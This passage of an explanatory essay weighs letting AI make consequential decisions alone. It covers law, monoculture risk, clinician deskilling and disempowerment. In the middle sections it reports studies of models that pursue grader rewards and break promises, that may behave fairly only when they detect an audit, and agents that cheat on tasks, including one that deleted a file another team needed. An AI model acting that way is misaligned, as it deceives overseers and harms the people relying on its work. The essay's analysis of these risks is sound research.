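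The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but relaxed its limits on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies and public bodies may now let software alone make most decisions that significantly affect people. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a person intervene on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health records, so the Act loosens the rules less for AI in medicine than in lending.

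The United States has no general federal rule like Article 22. Colorado's act, one of the leading state laws, covers areas including lending, hiring, health care, housing and public benefits. It allows software to decide first. A refused person can then ask for review by someone who has the training and authority to change the decision, looks at the original evidence and does not simply default to the software's answer. But the company has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

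The *Loomis* ruling covers a narrow field but is stricter. It bars courts from treating a risk score as "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community.

| Rule | Would it forbid AI alone that was shown to be better? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes for significant decisions, unless the contract, legal or consent exception applies |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Generally no, if people can monitor and override the system |
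| UK act of 2025 | No for most decisions, but often yes for those using sensitive data |
| Colorado's act | No, though a refused person can usually ask for human review |
| *Loomis* in Wisconsin | Yes, when a court decides whether an offender can safely stay in the community |

Even where AI is allowed to decide alone, people will decide some of the appeals because of rights to human review, and the bank would have to check that their decisions corrected more mistakes than they added. Article 22 also allows exceptions, so a government with good evidence that AI alone was better at a particular decision could pass a law authorizing it, with safeguards for the people affected.

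## What could go wrong if such decisions were handed over everywhere?

Most evidence for letting AI decide alone comes from comparisons at a single lender, hospital or court. An AI could do better in every one of these comparisons and still do harm once nearly all institutions relied on it, because some problems arise only when many institutions make the same change.

### Two employers and one list

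When many institutions rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it a "monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single variety of a crop, which can let one disease destroy the whole harvest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse on average even if nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

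In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that both firms can use. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top applicant on its list, and the second takes the highest remaining applicant on its own list.

Suppose only one of three applicants is good. A recruiter ranks that applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 61% of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the good applicant. The figures use the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of applicants it puts in the wrong order.

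| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 43.9% chance of hiring the good applicant, slightly lower than the 44.2% it had when both used recruiters. With two recruiters, one may notice what the other missed, but if both firms use the algorithm and it ranks the good applicant last, neither hires that person.

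The loss is small, and a good enough algorithm removes it. In this example, both firms gain from sharing an algorithm if it ranks the good applicant first more than about 62% of the time. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%, and in another standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that a hiring market of this kind could lose, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such a market. So if future AI is much better than people, lower average quality is a weak objection to using it everywhere.

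### Refused by every bank

When every institution uses the same algorithm, the people it gets wrong can be much worse off. Suppose 100,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to the same five banks. If loan officers at each bank wrongly refuse 10% of them, independently of the other banks, there are 50,000 wrongful refusals, but only about one person is refused by all five. Now suppose all five banks use one AI that wrongly refuses 5%. The number of wrongful refusals drops to 25,000, but the same 5,000 people receive all of them and can't borrow from any of the banks.

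*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenization. The contrast would be smaller in practice, because officers at different banks read the same credit reports and make some of the same mistakes. But no bank could find the problem in its own records, which would show only that its error rate had halved. To find it, a regulator would have to link the records of all five banks.

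Shared methods can also fail together when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who say that lenders were assessing credit in increasingly similar ways and that these methods failed together when the economy changed.

Banks could reduce the danger by using AI from different developers, and refused applicants could have a right to a second decision from a different system. Both measures would help only if the systems made different mistakes, which a regulator could test by giving them the same files. Adding a loan officer at each bank would help only if the officers often rejected the AI's advice for good reasons, because five officers who always followed the same software would refuse the same 5,000 people.

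### Doctors who stop practicing

If AI fails, people have to take over, but they may have lost the skill to do so. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes the best-known evidence, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centers introduced AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors used it for some patients but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

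Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations, compared with 22.4% of 648 afterwards. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

However, the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and it didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. Differences between the patients may explain some of the fall, although the later group included more men, which should have raised the rate because men have more adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, treats the result as an early signal.

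A later trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
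| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' skills may have suffered only temporarily, because those doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their performance. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a modest change, because some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

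Both studies concern doctors who kept performing colonoscopies, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if AI made every decision for ten years. Existing staff would get no practice at making those decisions, and new staff might never learn how. People might also stop training before AI is ready to replace them, because few students would choose a job they expect to disappear. An institution would then have nobody to take over from the AI, and no good human-AI team to compare it with.

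A bank could prevent this by sending some applications to people, but a small share may not keep enough staff in practice for an emergency. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications a year and sends 5% to loan officers, each of whom needs to decide 500 a year to stay in practice. That is enough work for ten officers. If the software failed and each officer could decide 4,400 applications a year working full time, together they could handle 44,000, fewer than half of the total.

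### When a good score says little about conduct

The comparisons between AI and teams also assume that AI behaves in use as it does in tests. Developers often train AI models by having an automated grader score their answers and making high-scoring behavior more likely. A model may then learn to do whatever the grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a trustworthy one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

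To separate the two, the researchers trained copies of the same model on invented documents about its grader. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task, and others that it rewarded honesty. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing the task. In a version from early in the training of OpenAI's o3, the copy that had learned the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. In a later version, the figures were 87% and 9%. These versions had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. They do show that more training of this kind can make a model's honesty depend more on what it has learned about what its grader rewards.

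A reward-seeking model could also behave fairly only when it is being graded, as in a fairness audit. Suppose an auditor sends a lending model invented applications that differ only in the applicant's race. If the model recognized the test, it could treat these applications equally and still treat real applicants differently. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognized some tests and adjusted their answers, though nobody has shown this happening with loans.

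Some models also cheat openly. The security company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using. An institution can't assume that one model is honest because another is, even if both come from the same company.

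Cheating can also inflate the test scores that would justify letting AI decide alone. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its tests of what models can do (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). A model may appear to have solved a difficult problem when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. NIST, the American standards agency, recommends that evaluators share methods for detecting and preventing such cheating.

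Some tests are easier to cheat on than others. A model that reads one loan file and returns a number has far fewer ways to cheat than an agent that can search records and change files. Real outcomes are also harder to fake than test answers, so a bank that makes random test loans has good evidence. Courts and child protection agencies rarely have such evidence, so they have more reason to worry. Their auditors could hide test cases among real ones and check whether a model behaves differently when a case looks like a test.

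### What people ask a machine to do

People may behave worse when they delegate to AI, even if the AI does exactly what they ask. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) tested this with a game in which participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it.

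| Who reported, and how participants instructed the program | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Participants themselves | about 95% |
| Program, with a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Program, trained on examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| Program, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People who had to write "if the die shows 2, report 6" could hardly pretend they weren't lying. The dial let them ask for the same result without writing such a rule. A bank manager who tells software to maximize profit could similarly end up overcharging people who don't compare offers, without ever deciding to.

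The researchers also compared language models with human helpers given written instructions. When the instructions asked for maximum cheating, people complied in about 25% to 40% of cases, although refusing cost them money. The models complied in about 60% to 95%. An official who wants to accuse benefit claimants on weak evidence needs employees who will go along with it, and some may refuse or tell a journalist. Software removes that obstacle unless its designers have built it to refuse.

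These experiments involved small sums and models from 2023 and 2024. In the die game, there was no clear difference in how much dishonesty people's written instructions asked of machines and of other people, and in a second game about taxes the difference was small. The results suggest that institutions could reduce dishonesty by requiring managers to write explicit rules instead of setting a vague goal, and by keeping those rules for auditors to read. Explicitly forbidding false reports also made the models much more honest, especially when the ban came at the end of the user's instructions.

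### Why rivals might not wait

An institution that understood these risks might still let AI decide alone because its competitors had. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary arms race. Military AI begins to make better decisions than officers, so giving it more influence seems sensible. New weapons then make attacks faster, and an army that waits for a person's approval could lose before it responds. Commanders would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their enemies to hold back, so each country gradually automates decisions it had promised to leave to people. One day a system mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates. Other countries' systems respond, and the war spreads before anyone finds the cause.

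Even a sensible leader who expects a 99% chance of losing a war without automation may accept a 10% chance of catastrophe with it, although everyone would be safer if no side automated.

The same work gives two historical examples. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. In 2010 automated trading programs reacted to one another and erased about a trillion dollars in share value within minutes, although the market soon recovered. Petrov's decision doesn't prove that people usually override machines well. But a reviewer who often rejects correct warnings may still be worth having if a wrong approval could start a nuclear war.

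Decisions about loans, diagnoses and benefits are less likely to escalate like this. Patients are rarely harmed by two hospitals' AI systems reacting to each other within seconds. Lending is a partial exception. If every bank's software became stricter at the first sign of a recession, more businesses could fail, and the software might then become even stricter.

Competition could push people out of these decisions too early. A bank that approves loans in seconds may take customers from one whose officers need two days, even if the officers make fewer mistakes. Each bank also has reason to save money by dismissing the officers it would need in an emergency, especially if it expects the government to help when every bank is in trouble.

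### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in six steps that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI never suddenly became more powerful or tried to seize control.

1. The economy, culture and government now serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
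3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one area make others worse. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence laws.
6. In the end, people might be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

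Decisions about individual cases are a small part of this, but they illustrate the second and third steps. A government that wants to jail its opponents needs judges and police officers to cooperate. If software made those decisions, the government would depend less on people's cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have little reason to represent its citizens.

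The argument is hard to test because nobody has seen a society run without human labor. Each step in it could also fail. For instance, voters might tax AI companies heavily and share the money. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Scandals and recessions could interrupt that progress. Australians stopped Robodebt, but they relied on courts in which people still made the decisions.

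The six steps are therefore a weak basis for predicting catastrophe, but they describe a harm that accuracy tests can't measure. An AI could make fewer mistakes than judges in every court and still leave citizens less able to resist a bad government. This is a stronger reason to keep people deciding criminal cases than to keep them reading skin photographs.

### What audits and a slower start could prevent

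Many of these dangers would be easier to manage if institutions handed over decisions in stages. Suppose a country's hospitals assess a million moles a year and learn the right answers within weeks. Suppose also that human-AI teams get 6% wrong and AI alone gets 4% wrong. If the hospitals leave a random 10% of cases with teams, they make 2,000 more mistakes a year than if AI alone assessed every mole.

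In return, some doctors stay in practice and the hospitals can keep comparing AI with teams. Suppose a hidden fault raises the AI's error rate from 4% to 14%, adding 7,500 mistakes a month. If the hospitals find the fault through this comparison after one month instead of a year, they prevent 82,500 mistakes. Keeping the teams would reduce mistakes overall if such faults occurred more often than about once every 40 years.

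A single hospital has little reason to pay for this if its rivals don't, so a regulator would probably have to require it. The regulator could also limit how many hospitals use one developer's AI. Neither rule would solve the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe. They argue that making each AI system do what its designers want isn't enough, because the trouble comes from how institutions change when they no longer need people. To address that, citizens would need to keep the legal power to change a system's goals or switch it off, and enough independent courts, journalists and officials to use that power.

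Requiring a person to approve every decision would do much less. A person who always approves doesn't prevent shared errors or hidden cheating. The rule might not even preserve skills, since the doctors in the Polish study were working with AI, and the JAMA essay predicts that doctors who rely on AI will lose skills too. Giving people real authority to refuse could still matter, as the human helpers in the dishonesty experiments showed.

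Waiting has drawbacks too. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. With AI, doctors could remove growths before they became cancer in eight more patients out of every 100. A hospital that refused the AI to protect its doctors' skills would be accepting the lower detection rate for today's patients. But the trials tested doctors working with AI, so they don't show what patients might lose if hospitals refused to let AI decide alone. Many of the extra growths are also tiny. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomized trial has yet shown that this kind of AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

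Handing decisions to AI too early is harder to undo than waiting too long. A hospital that waits a year too long can still hand over its cases, although some patients will have been harmed in the meantime. A hospital that dismisses its specialists and stops training new ones may need many years to rebuild that expertise if the AI turns out to be worse than the tests suggested.
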